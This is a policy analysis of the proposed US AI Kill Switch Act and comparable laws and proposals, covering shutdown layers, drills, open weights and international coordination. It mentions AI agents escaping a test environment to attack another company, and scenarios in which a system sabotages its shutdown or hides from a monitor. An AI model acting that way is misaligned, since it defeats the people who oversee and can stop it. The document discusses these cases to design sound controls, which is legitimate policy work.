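The bill specifies what a company must be able to achieve but not the layer at which it must act, and it never defines "shut down". Anthropic suspended Fable 5 by having its interface reject one model name, and OpenAI's Control Room makes the serving software refuse a job's requests. Applied to every user, controls like these would plausibly stop inference and end access. A company could argue that they also shut the system down, even if it couldn't cut power through its management controllers.

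A law that named a particular layer could soon be out of date, and the lowest layer is often the wrong one to use. A forced power-off erases the contents of memory, which might include telemetry that the company must preserve. If a model misbehaves without resisting control, blocking its requests is less disruptive and usually enough.

However, two of the bill's triggers, sabotaging a shutdown and hiding from a monitor, describe a system that is interfering with its own controls. A software switch is least reliable in that situation, because an agent with root access to a server may be able to remove it. A company could therefore comply with the Act and still have its switch fail in the kind of emergency the Act is meant for.

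The Secretary could address this in the binding rules, for example by requiring at least one way of stopping inference that doesn't depend on the host's operating system. But CISA's shutdown standards would be voluntary. They would also be due 180 days after the bill becomes law, while the binding rules would be due after 90, so companies might have to build their switches before seeing them.

The bill doesn't require drills either. Officials would have to verify a shutdown only after a company reported carrying out an order, so the first full test of a switch could come during a real emergency. The bill also doesn't set a time limit in hours, so it isn't clear whether a delay as long as the one before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 would break the law.

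### A model that escapes from a test

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. It covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

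Neither point is conclusive. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have escaped to attack another company are arguably no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It also defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing used to develop it, so a company that has to comply because of a released model might have to comply for its unreleased models too.

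*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face incident and the suspension of Anthropic's models. An official would also have to stretch the definition of a loss-of-control scenario to cover the Anthropic case. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model caused no known deaths and did not resist a shutdown. It was doing what its users asked, although Anthropic had not intended it to.

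A competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would deal with unreleased models more directly. It was introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred.

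The FRONTIER Act measures a model's size by the number of operations used to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is 10^26 operations, so a fall in cloud prices would not affect whether a model meets it. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a provisional order under the Act could lapse after about 45 days, and a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

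The disadvantage is that officials would have to predict a catastrophe instead of responding to an actual event. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which leaves them a lot of discretion. The definition of a reportable incident is broad too. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, it includes any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

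The FRONTIER Act also gives more attention to oversight than to the means of shutting a model down. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists incident reporting, independent audits and continuing safety assessments among the Act's requirements, but no duty to maintain a shutdown capability. A shutdown order is less useful if the developer has not built a reliable way to carry it out.

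### Published weights and dependent hospitals

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach few copies of a model with published weights. If the developer also sells access to the model and earns enough from it, the Secretary could order the developer to stop its service. Other organisations could keep running their copies. The bill would cover each of them only if it offered the model to third parties and earned $500 million from it, so the company with eight servers would be exempt. A thousand hosting companies that each earned $10 million would also be exempt, even though they would earn $10 billion together.

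The bill tells the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how developers make weights available. A stricter rule might require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of a model. No developer that had published its weights could comply, so the rule would in effect ban publishing the weights of the largest models. The bill doesn't clearly authorise such a rule, and the rule wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

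An effective shutdown order could itself cause harm, for example if several hospitals send urgent scans to the covered model that the developer is ordered to stop. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. For emergency orders, however, the bill requires proportionality to the incident and doesn't mention harm from the shutdown itself.

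The hospitals might not hear about the order until the service had stopped, and they could not ask the Secretary to reconsider it, because only the company that received the order can do that. The best protection would probably be a rule requiring developers to keep an earlier version or a backup system ready for such customers. The bill lists this among the measures the Secretary must consider. An earlier version would be safer, because a backup running the same model might fail for the same reason.

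### Thierer's objections and the sponsors' case

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the minimum the law requires, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety".

Thierer's objection is serious because the bill doesn't specify the layer where the switch must operate or require drills. A company could install a switch in its serving software, satisfy the regulator and never find out whether the switch works against a system that resists. But the objection is stronger against a weak requirement than against any requirement. Lieu's office points out that developers currently have no legal duty to keep a working switch, and the bill would not stop them from competing to build better ones. Requiring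 realistic tests would address much of Thierer's objection.

Thierer's other main worry is misuse. He considers any government-mandated kill switch over an information system "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and he sees it as a threat to free speech. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because of similar concerns.

One detail of the bill supports him. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or their terms of service. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions if they were proportionate. A company's terms may forbid a lot of lawful speech, so an official looking for a pretext might find one there.

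The sponsors made their case before Thierer's criticism appeared, but part of their case is relevant to misuse. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models, and argues for a graduated response instead. This is a good argument, because the government already has blunt powers, and a power subject to proportionality, review and a report to Congress might be less dangerous. But the bill doesn't restrict the use of export law, so a future administration could choose whichever power had fewer safeguards.

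The two sides also disagree about competition. Thierer thinks regulation could disadvantage American developers against Chinese ones. The Reason article compares AI to commercial drones, and attributes China's lead in drones to strict US approval rules. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust systems that a developer can stop. Neither analogy is evidence about AI, and the burden on developers would depend mostly on what the rules require, since large developers can already cut off access to their models.

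### The bill's prospects

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast, but that leaves little time. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill's chances in the House should be better next year. Democrats will control both chambers, and they have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest position in the House. Lau and colleagues report that the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs, has members from both parties. But President Trump has opposed measures that could hold the industry back. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that some lawmakers wanted companies to preserve a kill switch, but that there was no clear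 consensus on what a final law would contain.

### Europe's stop button and California's vetoed bill

The European Union has already passed a law imposing a similar duty, though for different systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe-state requirement would help the hospitals, because it makes designers think in advance about what happens after the stop.

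A system is "high-risk" because of how it is used, such as to screen job applicants or as a safety component of a medical device, not because of how much it cost to train. Article 14 therefore gives the person using an individual system a way to stop it. It doesn't provide for an emergency order to the developer of a large model, though other articles allow authorities to restrict or withdraw dangerous products. The EU has postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

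California nearly enacted an earlier law that was stronger in one respect. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That included stopping the training and all copies under the developer's control.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. A cloud company could then have stopped a model by shutting down the machines it ran on, even if the developer's own switch had failed. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such requirement.

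Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to the same criticism, because its threshold is also $100 million.

| Law or proposal | Must companies keep a switch? | Can a government order its use? | Can officials use it directly? | Status in early December 2026 |
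|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Yes, after an incident | No | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Not among its main listed duties | Yes, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | No | In House committees; a sponsor is revising it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | No | No | Blocked in the Senate |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk uses | Not under this article | No | Passed; duty postponed |
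| California's SB 1047 | Yes, including cluster operators | No emergency power, but the state could sue | No | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Chip licences with government-held keys | The chip contains it | Yes | Yes, by refusing renewal | Proposal |

### Dividing the power among several states

Each of these laws applies only within its own jurisdiction. Suppose copies of a dangerous model are running on local companies' servers in the United States, Germany and Malaysia. An American order could stop the copies in the United States, but the German and Malaysian governments would each need their own power to order a shutdown, and would have to use it at about the same time. If Malaysia took a day longer to decide, an agent using the model could keep working there for that day.

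Ansari reviews several proposals for international control. One would combine an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, with an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, a "Global Compute Pause Button", would use registries of chips, offline licensing and built-in limits on how many operations a chip can perform. A third is a treaty under which states would verify one another's compliance.

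These proposals are still concepts or at an early stage of negotiation, according to Ansari, and they all depend on hardware that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. The political design is at least as difficult. States would have to agree on who decides that an emergency exists, how many governments must consent to a shutdown, what happens when one refuses, and whether a government could act alone to stop a model that threatened its citizens. They could then carry out these decisions by sharing the keys to usage licences, as Petrie and colleagues propose.

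Only a few companies can manufacture advanced AI chips, so a small number of governments could currently put controls into most of the supply. Ansari warns that this concentration is declining and may not last through the years needed to develop the hardware for those controls.

Ansari argues that the hardware for a treaty should reveal tampering, as the IAEA's safeguards do, but need not prevent it. That standard is sensible for counting chips or checking how a state has used them, because the other states have time to respond to a violation. It is less adequate for an off-switch, because if a government disabled the switch on its own chips, the other states would learn that it had cheated, but the model would still be running.
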